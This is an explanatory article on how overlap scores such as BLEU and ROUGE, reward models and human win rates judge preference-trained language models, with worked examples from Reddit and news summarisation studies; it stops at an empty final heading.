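# Measuring what preference training does to a language model: overlap scores, reference-free scores and actual helpfulness

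## What the scores measure and what preference training changes

Preference training is a stage in building a language model, a program that writes text one word or word fragment at a time. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, have a person or another model pick the better one, and adjust the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on these methods, lists preference training as one of three kinds of training that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to answer in the expected format. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards improves it on tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics and code. Preference training mostly shapes style and other qualities that people recognise but find hard to quantify, with a smaller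 gain in capability.

Qualities of that kind are also hard to measure, and the measures can contradict one another. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries from the preference-trained models, but those models scored slightly lower on ROUGE, a standard score that counts the words a summary shares with one written by a person. If readers' preferences and ROUGE are both supposed to measure quality, one of them is wrong about whether preference training improved the summaries. Even if the readers were right about what they liked, the summaries they chose may not have served them better, since a pleasant summary can omit or misstate what matters.

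### Overlap scores: BLEU and ROUGE

A reference is a text, usually written by a person, that evaluators use as an example of a good answer. An overlap score counts the words or word sequences that an output shares with the reference. The two best-known overlap scores predate the language models that evaluators now test with them.

BLEU comes from machine translation. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU* (2002), wanted a check that developers could run after every daily change to a system, because human evaluations took weeks or months. They assumed that the closer a translation is to a professional human one, the better it is. The score uses n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words, and precision, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in a reference. Plain precision can give a bad translation a perfect score. The output "the the the the the the the" has a precision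 of 7/7 against "The cat is on the mat", because every word in the output occurs in the reference. BLEU therefore clips each n-gram's count at the highest number of times it occurs in any single reference. "The" occurs twice in this one, so the clipped precision is 2/7.

Very short outputs are the other loophole. The two words "of the" can have perfect precision against a long sentence, so BLEU multiplies the result by a brevity penalty, BP:

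$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP}\cdot\exp\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n \log p_n\Big), \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c > r\\ e^{\,1-r/c} & \text{if } c \le r\end{cases}$$

Here p_n is the clipped n-gram precision over the whole test set, c is the total length of the outputs, and r is the total length of the references, counting only the reference closest in length to the output for each sentence. The usual setting is N = 4 with equal weights w_n = 1/4, which makes the second factor the geometric mean of four precisions. If the outputs are half as long as the references, the length penalty reduces the score to e⁻¹, or about 37%, of what it would otherwise be. BLEU ranges from 0 to 1, though many later papers multiply it by 100 and report it in points.

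A translation gets a perfect BLEU score only if it is nearly identical to a reference, and good human translations score far lower. In the original test, a human translator scored 0.35 against four references and 0.26 against two. Papineni and colleagues also warned that BLEU need only match human judgement on average over a test set. It can misjudge individual phrases, so a system that writes "East Asian economy" is penalised heavily if every reference uses "economy of East Asia". Their main evidence was a correlation of 0.99 between BLEU scores and the ratings of native English speakers. They compared only five "systems", two of which were human translators, and a high correlation is easier to get when quality varies so widely. BLEU did, however, rank the two closest machine systems in the same order as the judges.

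ROUGE carried the idea over to summaries. Lin, in *ROUGE* (2004), developed it around the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a large American evaluation of summarisation systems, where even simple manual grading would have taken more than 3,000 hours. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words and ROUGE-2 shared pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Each version has the following forms:

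- recall R = matches ÷ units in the reference
- precision P = matches ÷ units in the output
- F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

The units are words for ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L and word pairs for ROUGE-2. With the reference "police killed the gunman", recall comes out as follows for two of Lin's example sentences and, in the last row, for a paraphrase that is not Lin's:

| Output | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
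| police kill the gunman | 3/4 | 1/3 | 3/4 |
| the gunman kill police | 3/4 | 1/3 | 2/4 |
| officers shot the attacker dead | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |

The sentence that swaps killer and victim beats the correct paraphrase on all three scores.

Whether an evaluator reports recall or F1 also matters. DUC used recall alone, which suits a contest that fixes the length of summaries in advance. Without a fixed length, recall tends to grow as words are added. F1 also includes precision, so it can fall when a longer output adds few matches. Suppose a reference has 30 words. An output of 30 words with 15 matches has an F1 of 0.50. An output of 45 words with 17 matches has better recall (0.57 against 0.50), but its precision is only 0.38 and its F1 drops to 0.45. A training method that makes summaries longer can thus raise ROUGE recall and lower ROUGE F1 on the same outputs.

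ROUGE was tested against human judgments from DUC. The judges estimated how much of the content of one human-written summary the candidate covered, but did not rate how useful the candidate was. Lin found that ROUGE-2 correlated with these coverage scores at 0.99 on the 2002 single-document summaries of about 100 words, while ROUGE-L reached only 0.49 to 0.65 on summaries of the same length that drew on several documents. The high correlations show that word overlap can be used to estimate shared content. The DUC data could not show whether sharing content with one reference makes a summary good.

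### Reference-free scores

References take a lot of work to write, and some tasks, such as open conversation, have so many acceptable answers that a few references cover only a small fraction of them. A reference-free score uses only the prompt and the output. *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki, 2025) surveys many such methods. For preference training, it is convenient to sort them into quality metrics, reward models and model judges.

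A quality metric is a program that scores outputs for a particular task. COMET-QE, a translation metric trained on human ratings, takes a source sentence and its translation and predicts the rating a person would give. Other metrics test whether the output corresponds to the source. One method for summaries has a question-answering system answer the same question from the article and from the summary, then checks whether the answers match. Ito and colleagues note that these checks suit factual faithfulness but are hard to apply to faults such as verbosity, incoherence or rudeness.

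A reward model is a language model whose output layer has been changed to return a single number, which predicts how much people will like an answer. It is trained on comparisons between answers instead of ratings. A model judge needs no special training. An evaluator prompts a general language model to grade an answer or choose the better of two, and the model outputs text, with an explanation if the prompt asks for one.

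Besides evaluating models with quality metrics, developers use them to pick the best of several outputs, filter training data and supply the reward in reinforcement learning. They may therefore evaluate a model with the same metric they used to train it.

### Preference training step by step

The standard recipe starts from a supervised baseline, a model trained to imitate example answers. For a prompt x and an example answer y, this training minimises −log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to the whole answer. This raises the probability of each word in the example answer, given the words before it.

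Developers then sample pairs of answers, often from the supervised baseline itself, and people mark the better one in each pair. Write y_w for the winner and y_l for the loser. A reward model r learns to reproduce these choices under the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, which makes the probability of a choice depend on the difference between two hidden scores. The loss, averaged over all comparisons, is

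$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A difference of 0 predicts an even split, a difference of 1 predicts that people choose the first answer 73% of the time, and a difference of 2 predicts 88%. Adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves these predictions unchanged, so a reward of 3.2 has no meaning on its own. Stiennon and colleagues chose a zero point by setting the average reward of the human reference summaries to 0.

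In the last step the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (classically PPO, short for proximal policy optimisation) makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity it maximises includes a deduction:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{sup}}(y\mid x)}$$

where π_sup is the supervised baseline. Averaged over the model's answers, the logarithm is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output distribution has moved from that of the baseline, and β sets the price of moving. With β = 0.05, the value for the final models of Stiennon and colleagues, an answer that has become ten times as likely as it was under the baseline loses about 0.12 of reward. The penalty keeps the model from collapsing onto a single type of answer. It also keeps the outputs close to the kind of text on which the reward model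 learned, outside of which its scores are unreliable.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. The objective above has a known optimum, in which the probability of each answer is proportional to π_sup(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving this for r gives β log(π/π_sup) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and that term cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Substituting into the reward-model loss yields the DPO loss:

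$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{sup}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{sup}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Training on it raises the probability of winners relative to losers, with most weight on the pairs that the model currently orders wrongly. (The literature calls π_sup the "reference model", an unlucky name, since it has nothing to do with reference texts.)

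### Three meanings of "improvement"

A claim that preference training improved a model may mean that a score went up. It may also mean that the model's win rate went up, which is the share of comparisons in which people choose its answer over another system's. Or it may mean that the answers became more helpful because they serve the user's purpose better, as shown by their correctness or by what the user achieves with them. Papers often switch between these claims without saying so.

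An evaluator can test the link between scores and win rates directly by computing the agreement rate, the share of answer pairs on which the score and a person choose the same answer. Random guessing gives 50%. A reward model should do well because it was trained only to predict such choices. But it learned from a limited set of comparisons, and optimising a language model hard enough to raise its score leads to over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising while true quality falls. Agreement measured before this optimisation therefore does not guarantee agreement after it.

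The link between win rates and helpfulness is harder to check. A win rate depends on the opponent, the prompts, the instructions and the judges, who are usually hired labellers rather than the users who will act on the answer. In one published comparison, which Stiennon and colleagues picked for its difficulty, four of seven labellers chose a summary that misstated the post over an accurate one that missed its point. Either choice is defensible, because which summary would have helped a reader more depends on what the reader wanted it for, and the vote does not record that.

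### The target that preference training drops

These definitions make the disagreement over the Reddit summaries less surprising. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) writes imitation and reinforcement learning in a common form. Both change how likely a text is by an amount that depends on a weight. In imitation, the text is the example answer from the dataset, and every word has a weight of 1. In reinforcement learning from preferences, the model writes the text, and the weight is the text's reward minus the KL deduction, which can be positive or negative.

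Imitation thus pulls the model towards the example answers. In a summarisation or translation dataset, these are the same sort of text as the references in the test set, and overlap scores reward outputs for resembling those references. Imitation uses the probability the model assigns to the human text, while the score uses the words of the model's own output, but both favour the same sort of text. Stiennon and colleagues point out that imitation does not distinguish an important error, such as an invented fact, from a harmless one, such as a different synonym, and that it teaches the model to reproduce poor human examples along with good ones. Overlap scores also fail to separate important errors from harmless ones, and they reward resemblance to a reference even when the reference is poor. A supervised baseline can therefore score well on ROUGE partly because it was trained to produce the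 kind of text that ROUGE rewards.

Preference training has no such target. Labellers may compare a human reference with other answers, as they did in the Reddit experiment, but the reference gets no special treatment and they can prefer another answer. Only the KL penalty still moves the model towards the references, and it does so indirectly, by keeping the model close to a baseline that was trained to imitate similar texts.

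The usual defence of overlap scores is also weaker here. Papineni and colleagues relied on errors cancelling out over a large test set, on the grounds that BLEU treats all systems alike and that the references come from translators with different styles. Averaging removes random errors, but preference training may shift every output in the same direction, for example towards greater length or a different choice of what to mention. A larger test set will only measure that shift more precisely. Overlap does not have to fall, however. If the references are already the kind of answer that people prefer, a model that moves towards the preferences also moves towards the references, and the score can rise because the outputs are closer to what people prefer.

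## Reddit summaries: people prefer the model that scores slightly lower on ROUGE

In the Reddit experiment, people preferred summaries from the model that scored slightly lower on ROUGE, an overlap score. We can find out why because Stiennon and colleagues, then at OpenAI, published their comparisons, their instructions to labellers and the rates at which ROUGE agreed with those labellers.

### The experiment

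Reddit users often end a long post with a "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"), a summary of a sentence or two. These summaries were the references. The researchers started with about 3 million posts and removed duplicates, posts from forums that outsiders would struggle to follow, and posts of more than 512 tokens (words or word fragments). They then kept only posts with a summary of 24 to 48 tokens, which left 123,169 posts, about two-thirds of them on relationships. They chose this narrow range to limit the influence of length on the comparisons.

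The models had to write summaries of fewer than 48 tokens that conveyed the post as faithfully as possible to someone who reads nothing else. The researchers hired labellers through a freelancing site and two labelling firms, and gave them paid training with feedback on which summary the researchers had chosen and why. They kept labellers who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, and later dismissed the weakest. Labellers first read the summaries without the post and wrote down what each seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss once you know the story. They then compared the two summaries on a nine-point scale of confidence.

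The published dataset has 64,832 comparisons. In about 28,000 of them, one of the two summaries was the reference, written by the original poster, so the reward model could learn directly when people prefer it. On pairs of summaries from the smaller supervised baseline, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, so the labellers applied the researchers' standard about as consistently as the researchers did. Since careful readers disagree on about a quarter of these pairs, no score could match all of their judgments.

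### What the labellers preferred

Stiennon and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Labellers preferred the 1.3B preference-trained model's summaries to the references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large and about 70% for the 6.7B preference-trained model. Labellers also rated summaries from 1 to 7. They gave a 7 overall to 45% of the 6.7B preference-trained model's summaries, 20% of the 6.7B supervised baseline's and 23% of the references. The preference-trained model improved on the baseline in accuracy and coherence, but its largest gain was in coverage, the share of the post's important information that the summary includes.

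The preference-trained models also wrote longer summaries, which raises the suspicion that labellers simply liked length. To test this, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the comparisons, with the identity of the two systems and the ratio of the two lengths as inputs. In symbols, with q for a system's quality:

$$\log\frac{P(A\text{ beats }B)}{P(B\text{ beats }A)} = q_A - q_B + b\,\log\frac{\text{length}_A}{\text{length}_B}$$

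Setting the lengths equal removes the last term and leaves an estimate of the preference between summaries of the same length. With this correction, the 6.7B model's win rate over the references fell by about 5 points, to about 65%. Length accounted for roughly a third of its lead over the supervised baseline. The correction may be too strict, because a longer summary can cover more of the post, and coverage was one of the things the labellers had to judge.

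Another weakness of the comparison is that the supervised models learned from what Reddit users had written, while the preference-trained models also drew on thousands of hours of work by trained labellers. A fairer baseline would have learned from summaries that the same labellers wrote in the same number of hours, but the researchers found this too expensive. Better data may therefore explain part of the gap between 61% and 43%. This matters little for the test of ROUGE, because people clearly preferred one set of summaries, whatever the cause.

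### ROUGE before and after

For the main evaluation, the models generated summaries at temperature 0, always picking the most likely next token. Higher temperatures add randomness. The preference-trained models scored slightly lower on ROUGE at this setting.

Exact figures for the same task come from Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, who used the same posts and comparisons at Google with a different family of models. They first trained a ranking model on the human comparisons. It then ranked summaries sampled from their supervised baseline, which gave them pairs with a winner y_w and a loser y_l. Training on those pairs minimised

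$$\max\big(0,\;\delta-\log\pi(y_w\mid x)+\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big)-\lambda\log\pi(y_{\text{target}}\mid x)$$

The first term pushes the winner's probability above the loser's until the gap in log probability reaches δ. The second term keeps the model imitating a target text, either the reference or the best of the model's own samples.

| Model | Words per summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Win rate over references, by the ranking model |
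|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, 770M | 23.57 | 35.10 | 12.87 | 26.81 | 45% |
| Preference-trained, 770M | 37.96 | 34.49 | 11.92 | 25.35 | 86% |
| Supervised, 11B | 24.07 | 36.45 | 14.11 | 28.38 | 62% |
| Preference-trained, 11B | 36.90 | 35.83 | 12.87 | 26.63 | 96% |

The ranking model supplied both the training signal and the win rates in the last column, so those win rates are not independent evidence. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked crowd workers to choose among four summaries of each of 100 posts, with three workers per post. The preference-trained entry, a close variant of the 770M model in the table with a ROUGE-L of 25.54, won 73% of the time, compared with 13% for the reference and 5% for the supervised baseline.

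When two models are trained the same way, the larger one has higher ROUGE scores and a higher win rate, so a developer who used ROUGE to choose between the two supervised models would pick the better one. ROUGE does not reliably rank models trained in different ways. The 11B supervised model has the best ROUGE scores of the four, but its win rate is 24 points below the 770M preference-trained model's.

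### One post, counted by hand

Readers can follow the count word by word in a short example from Stiennon and colleagues. A 20-year-old man asks for advice about his first date, which is tomorrow. He had a girlfriend for three years, but they never went on dates. He and a girl he met at a festival will cycle to the beach, and he feels "really nervous and excited". The table splits the reference and the two 6.7B models' summaries by topic (in the reference, "terrified" comes before the questions).

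| | Reference | Supervised | Preference-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| The date | First date after 3 years in a relationship | Going on a date with a girl I met a few days ago | Going on my first ever date tomorrow |
| The plan | going to the beach | going to the beach | cycling to the beach |
| The request | What to bring with me, what to do? | What should I bring, what should we do? | Would like some tips on what to do and bring. |
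| His feelings | terrified | | I'm a bit nervous and excited. Thanks! |

If we ignore punctuation and capitals and count "I'm" as one word, the reference has 21 words. The supervised summary has 25, of which 11 match: *a, beach, bring, date, do, going, the, to, what, what, with*. Its second "going" doesn't count as a match because the reference has only one. The preference-trained summary has 28 words, of which 11 match: *a, beach, bring, date, do, first, going, the, to, to, what*. F1 simplifies to twice the number of matches divided by the combined length of the summary and the reference.

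| | Supervised | Preference-trained |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 F1 | 2 × 11 / (25 + 21) = 0.48 | 2 × 11 / (28 + 21) = 0.45 |
| Matching word pairs | going to, to the, the beach | to the, the beach, what to, to do |
| ROUGE-2 F1 | 2 × 3 / (24 + 20) = 0.14 | 2 × 4 / (27 + 20) = 0.17 |
| Longest series in the same order | 10 words | 8 words |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 2 × 10 / (25 + 21) = 0.43 | 2 × 8 / (28 + 21) = 0.33 |

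The supervised summary scores higher on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L, and the preference-trained summary scores higher on ROUGE-2. None of the three scores reflects that the supervised summary leaves out the most important fact in the post, that this is a first date. The preference-trained summary includes that fact but gains only one matching word from it, "first", and the supervised summary offsets this by matching a second "what".

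Changing one word would also reverse the ROUGE-1 ranking. If the preference-trained summary had said "a bit terrified and excited", it would have had 12 matches and scored 0.49, ahead of the supervised summary. The writer of the post called himself nervous, so the edit would have raised the score while moving the summary away from his own words.

### Why overlap stops tracking quality

Part of the explanation is the cost of extra words under F1, which can be stated exactly. Suppose an output already has M matches, and its length and the reference's add up to S words, so that F1 = 2M/S. Adding k words with m new matches raises F1 only if

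$$\frac{m}{k} > \frac{M}{S} = \frac{F_1}{2}$$

Adding words to a summary therefore raises its score only if the fraction that match the reference is more than half the current F1, whether or not the words are true and useful. In the beach example, a summary that stops before the man's feelings scores 0.48, so the threshold is about 0.24. The last seven words contain one match, "a", a rate of 0.14. Including them lowers ROUGE-1 to 0.45, although they report something the man said about himself and the reference also mentions his feelings.

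The averages reported by Zhao and colleagues fit the same pattern. Their references average 27.11 words. If their ROUGE-1 figures are F1 scores, as is usual, and we treat the averages as describing a typical summary, the 770M supervised model matches about 8.9 words of the reference and the preference-trained model about 11.2. Recall therefore rises from about 33% to 41%. But the preference-trained model's 14 extra words add only 2.3 matches, a rate of 16%, which is below the 17.5% needed to keep F1 from falling. Precision drops from about 38% to 30%, and F1 ends slightly lower.

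Two further results from the same experiments suggest that the drop in ROUGE owes more to changes in length and content than to no longer training on the references. The 770M preference-trained model in the table kept imitating the references throughout preference training, yet its ROUGE-L was no higher than that of the variant that imitated its own best samples. Zhao and colleagues also trained a model only to imitate the best of eight samples, as chosen by the ranking model. Its summaries stayed close to the references in length, at 28.26 words. Its win rate by the ranking model rose from 45% to 65%, while its ROUGE-L barely changed, from 26.81 to 26.56.

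A deeper problem is that a summary can differ from the reference because it is better. While models write worse summaries than people do, getting closer to the human text usually means improving. This is no longer a safe assumption once labellers prefer a model's summaries to the references about 70% of the time. The beach reference, for example, is misleading. "First date after 3 years in a relationship" wrongly suggests that the man is returning to dating after a break-up, and a more accurate summary doesn't earn a higher ROUGE score for avoiding the confusion.

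Comparing summaries with the post instead of a reference summary does not help much if the comparison still consists of counting shared words. *SAGE* (2025), a benchmark for measures of text similarity, tried this on the same 64,832 comparisons, predicting that people would choose the summary with the higher ROUGE score against the post. The prediction was right about 58% of the time.

Stiennon and colleagues also measured how often various scores matched a labeller's choice between two summaries. Both summaries in each pair came from the same model at temperature 0.7, so the matches could not be explained by one model being better than another.

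| Agreement with a labeller | 1.3B supervised | 6.7B supervised | 6.7B preference-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another labeller | 68.6% | 70.8% | 60.4% |
| 6.7B reward model | 70.8% | 69.7% | 62.3% |
| Choosing the longer summary | 54.4% | 56.9% | 55.8% |
| ROUGE | 57.7% | 56.9% | 49.9% |

ROUGE does only slightly better than guessing at first, and no better than guessing on the preference-trained model. The standard error on the last figure is 2.1 points, so the 7-point drop is unlikely to be chance.

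Some of the drop reflects harder comparisons, because labellers also agree less with one another on these summaries. If there is one true ranking and each labeller reads it with independent errors, the fall in agreement between labellers from 70.8% to 60.4% would lower ROUGE's figure from 56.9% to about 55%. The remaining five points of the drop need another cause. This is only a rough estimate, because the 60.4% is itself uncertain by about 6 points. The reward model still did clearly better than chance on the same hard pairs.

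The most likely cause is that preference training removed the differences that ROUGE could detect. When only one of two summaries stays on topic, it usually shares more words with any reasonable reference. When both are fluent and on topic, their ROUGE scores differ mostly because of word choice, such as "nervous" or "terrified". Length may have contributed as well. Among pairs from the 6.7B supervised model, the longer summary had the higher ROUGE score 60% of the time and labellers preferred it 57% of the time, so length alone produced some agreement between ROUGE and labellers. Zhao and colleagues found that this model's summaries averaged 24.6 words, which is shorter than the references, while those of its preference-trained successor averaged 33.0. Once a summary is longer than the reference, an extra word is less likely to match. The longer of two preference-trained summaries had the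 higher ROUGE score only 50% of the time, though labellers still tended to prefer it.

### Choosing the best of 2,048 summaries by ROUGE

Another way to test a score is to optimise for it and ask people to judge the result. Stiennon and colleagues sampled up to 2,048 summaries of a post from the 1.3B supervised baseline, kept the one with the highest ROUGE score, and had labellers judge it. They did the same with three of their reward models. As the number of samples grew, the summaries chosen by ROUGE stopped improving sooner, and at a much lower level of preference, than those chosen by any of the reward models. It is also possible to over-optimise for a reward model, but the summaries improved much more before that happened.

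ROUGE did worse in this comparison even though it was computed using the reference summary for each post, which would never be available in ordinary use. Relying on the reference also limits ROUGE, because the reference itself gets a perfect score and no other summary can score higher. A reward model has no such ceiling, so it can give a higher score to a summary that people like more than the reference.

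### Before-and-after scores from 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments show the same drop in ROUGE, with exceptions that help explain it. In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) scored three models on the Reddit posts before and after reinforcement learning from human comparisons. The models were BART, an older summarisation model, and GPT-J and LLaMA-3.2, which are general language models. AlignScore and FactCC are automatic scores that estimate whether the post supports the summary's statements.

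| Model | ROUGE-L | AlignScore | FactCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 25.8 → 22.6 | 84.9 → 73.1 | 43.2 → 41.5 |
| GPT-J | 26.8 → 23.4 | 89.6 → 81.5 | 30.9 → 34.1 |
| LLaMA-3.2 | 15.6 → 18.3 | 91.4 → 90.2 | 73.7 → 64.1 |

BART and GPT-J had been trained to imitate the references before their preference training, and both then lost more than three points of ROUGE-L. LLaMA had only been given an instruction to summarise. Its score started far below the other two and rose with preference training. Whether ROUGE rises or falls therefore depends on whether the model already imitates the references. If it does, preference training tends to move it away from them. A model that has not been trained on them may instead pick up some of the style of Reddit summaries from the comparisons.

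Ye and colleagues also trained the models with their own method, which takes preference labels from two factuality metrics instead of human judgments. This gave GPT-J an even lower ROUGE-L, 22.3, but raised its AlignScore to 93.8. ROUGE-L fell by a similar amount under both methods, although AlignScore fell by eight points under one and rose by four under the other. A developer who saw only the drop in ROUGE-L could not have told which model's AlignScore had improved.

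The fall in AlignScore under human comparisons is harder to interpret. People may have approved of less faithful summaries, but Stiennon and colleagues' labellers rated the preference-trained summaries as more accurate, and Zhao and colleagues' crowd workers judged 96.6% of them factual, against 94.9% for the supervised baseline. Either the newly trained models invent more, or the automatic scores penalise details that people accept, and the published figures are not enough to tell which.

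*Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization* (Harðarson, Loftsson and Ólafsson, 2025) found a sharper conflict in summaries of Icelandic supreme court rulings. An attorney ranked five models on 25 rulings, with 1 as the best rank.

| Model | ROUGE-L | Average rank | Legal accuracy (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-SW3, reinforcement learning | 0.177 | 2.20 | 2.56 |
| GPT-SW3, supervised | 0.180 | 2.36 | 2.68 |
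| Llama 2, DPO | 0.196 | 3.24 | 2.52 |
| Llama 2, supervised | 0.187 | 3.52 | 2.04 |
| GPT-SW3, DPO | 0.226 | 3.68 | 1.96 |

The attorney ranked the model with the lowest ROUGE score first and the one with the highest last. Across the five models, the rank correlation between ROUGE-L and the attorney's preference is −0.9. But the effect of preference training on ROUGE depended on the method. Reinforcement learning lowered the score slightly, while DPO raised it, and for Llama 2 the attorney also preferred the DPO version.

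The team tried several training lengths for its DPO models and kept the versions with the best ROUGE scores, which may explain part of the failure. The GPT-SW3 version they kept wrote a few summaries that earned full marks for legal accuracy and many that scored 1 or 2, which Harðarson and colleagues attribute to overfitting. With one main judge and 25 rulings, the small gap between first and second place means little, and two further experts who ranked summaries of five of the rulings preferred the supervised GPT-SW3 model. But all the experts ranked the DPO version of GPT-SW3, which had the best ROUGE score, below the other two GPT-SW3 models.

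Other recent work on the Reddit task measures progress by win rates, with a model judging the comparisons. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses a separate reward model to compare outputs with the references. *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) uses a reward model and GPT-4 to compare outputs with the supervised model's summaries. Neither method penalises a summary for departing from the reference, but both depend on how well the grading model predicts what people want.

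### Where ROUGE and people agree

At higher temperatures, the preference-trained models scored better on ROUGE than the supervised ones, so the ranking depends on a setting that has nothing to do with training. Random sampling makes a model choose unlikely words, some of which spoil the rest of the summary, and this can lower its ROUGE score. Preference training probably concentrates the model's probability on a smaller set of good answers, so it would choose such words less often. For the supervised models, lowering the temperature changed ROUGE more than increasing the size of the model did.

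ROUGE also matched labellers' ranking of the two 6.7B Reddit-trained models when Stiennon and colleagues had them summarise news articles, a task they had not been trained for. Labellers rated the preference-trained model at 5.25 out of 7 and the supervised one at 4.41. A third model of the same size, trained to imitate news references, scored much higher on ROUGE than the preference-trained model, but labellers rated it only slightly higher, at 5.40. Length alone could explain much of the ROUGE gap. The preference-trained model's news summaries averaged 175 characters and the references 314, so even if every word of a typical summary occurred in the reference, its F1 could not exceed about 0.72.

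## News summaries: the preferred system scores about seven ROUGE points lower

On the Reddit posts, models that had learned to imitate the references lost between one and four ROUGE-L points in preference training. Researchers already distrusted differences that small, but earlier work held that people would usually prefer a system that led by five ROUGE points or more. *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) found an exception. Readers in that study preferred a system that scored 7 points below the ROUGE leader on CNN articles and 20 points below it on BBC articles.

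### Three systems and 200 articles

The preferred system was text-davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that follows written instructions. As far as the researchers knew, OpenAI had not trained it on the standard news datasets. Its main rival was BRIO, then the best-scoring summarisation model. One version of BRIO was trained to imitate CNN and Daily Mail summaries, and another to imitate BBC summaries. The third system, T0, had learned many tasks from instructions, and its training data included both the CNN/Daily Mail and BBC datasets.

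Goyal and colleagues collected 100 articles each from CNN and the BBC, published between March and June 2022, because text-davinci-002 might have seen the older test articles during training. They asked the model for three sentences on each CNN article and one on each BBC article. They recruited 60 US residents for the CNN articles and 60 UK residents for the BBC articles, with three people reading each article. The readers got no definition of a good summary. They picked the best and worst of the three summaries based on what they would like to see while browsing the web, with ties allowed.

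The table gives the share of articles on which a majority chose each system. The ROUGE-L scores come from 500 older articles in each standard test set.

| System | CNN: best | CNN: worst | CNN: ROUGE-L | BBC: best | BBC: worst | BBC: ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 58% | 9% | 24.7 | 57% | 15% | 20.6 |
| BRIO | 36% | 24% | 31.4 | 20% | 56% | 41.0 |
| T0 | 8% | 67% | 28.5 | 30% | 29% | 35.8 |

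ROUGE-L ranks text-davinci-002 last on both sites. On the BBC articles, it ranks BRIO above T0, although readers named BRIO the worst system for more than half of those articles. BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of meaning instead of counting shared words, also ranks BRIO above text-davinci-002 on both sites.

Individual readers often disagreed. All three agreed on text-davinci-002 for fewer than 30% of the articles, and for more than 60% at least one reader chose the system that came second overall. The majority preference is still too large to be chance. Length doesn't explain it. On CNN articles, text-davinci-002's summaries were about nine words longer than BRIO's, but the correlation between extra length and extra votes was only 0.17 on CNN and 0.02 on the BBC.

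### References scraped from web pages

These datasets use text from news sites as reference summaries, although nobody wrote that text to be an example of a good summary. CNN/DailyMail uses the bullet-point highlights that the two websites print with their articles. XSum, the BBC dataset, uses the first sentence of each article as the summary and the rest as the article. Both methods provide hundreds of thousands of examples without the expense of paying writers.

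In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) had crowd workers rate these references alongside model summaries for 100 articles from each dataset. The model they call "Instruct Davinci" appears to be the same text-davinci-002. Workers judged whether each summary was faithful to the article and rated its coherence and relevance from 1 to 5.

| | CNN/DailyMail: faithful | Coherence | Relevance | XSum: faithful | Coherence | Relevance |
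|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scraped references | 84% | 3.20 | 3.94 | 37% | 4.13 | 3.00 |
| BRIO | 94% | 3.94 | 4.40 | 58% | 4.68 | 3.89 |
| text-davinci-002 | 99% | 4.15 | 4.60 | 97% | 4.41 | 4.28 |

The references come last in every column. One CNN/DailyMail reference begins "Rare tote is so exclusive" and doesn't name the brand, Hermes, until its last sentence, after naming two celebrities. It would be clear enough as bullet points under a headline about the handbag, but it reads poorly as a paragraph.

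XSum has a worse defect. Its references are the first sentences of news stories, which often give names and places that the rest of the story doesn't repeat. A model that sees only the rest can match such a reference only by guessing, so imitation teaches it to add details that the article doesn't support. The figure of 37% probably overstates how often the references are false, since the raters seem to have read the articles without their first sentences, which would make some true statements look unsupported. Still, imitating the references does make summaries less faithful. When Zhang and colleagues put five XSum references into text-davinci-002's prompt as examples, the share of faithful summaries fell from 97% to 77%, with no change to the model itself.

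The CNN version of BRIO instead copies heavily, favours the start of the article and includes many names and figures. Its summary of a story about mortgages opens with the average rate for the week ending June 2, to two decimal places. The summary from text-davinci-002 says that rates have dipped but remain well above last year's, and that buyers are struggling.

BRIO was at a further disadvantage on the BBC articles. Its XSum version was trained on articles with the first sentence removed, but Goyal and colleagues gave it whole articles, as a real user would. On about 30% of them it produced junk such as a photo credit, which the researchers replaced by hand with another of its outputs. Its ROUGE score comes from XSum test articles in the format it was trained on, so some of the disagreement between readers' preferences and ROUGE scores for BRIO and T0 may come from this change of input.

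### How much of the gap is length

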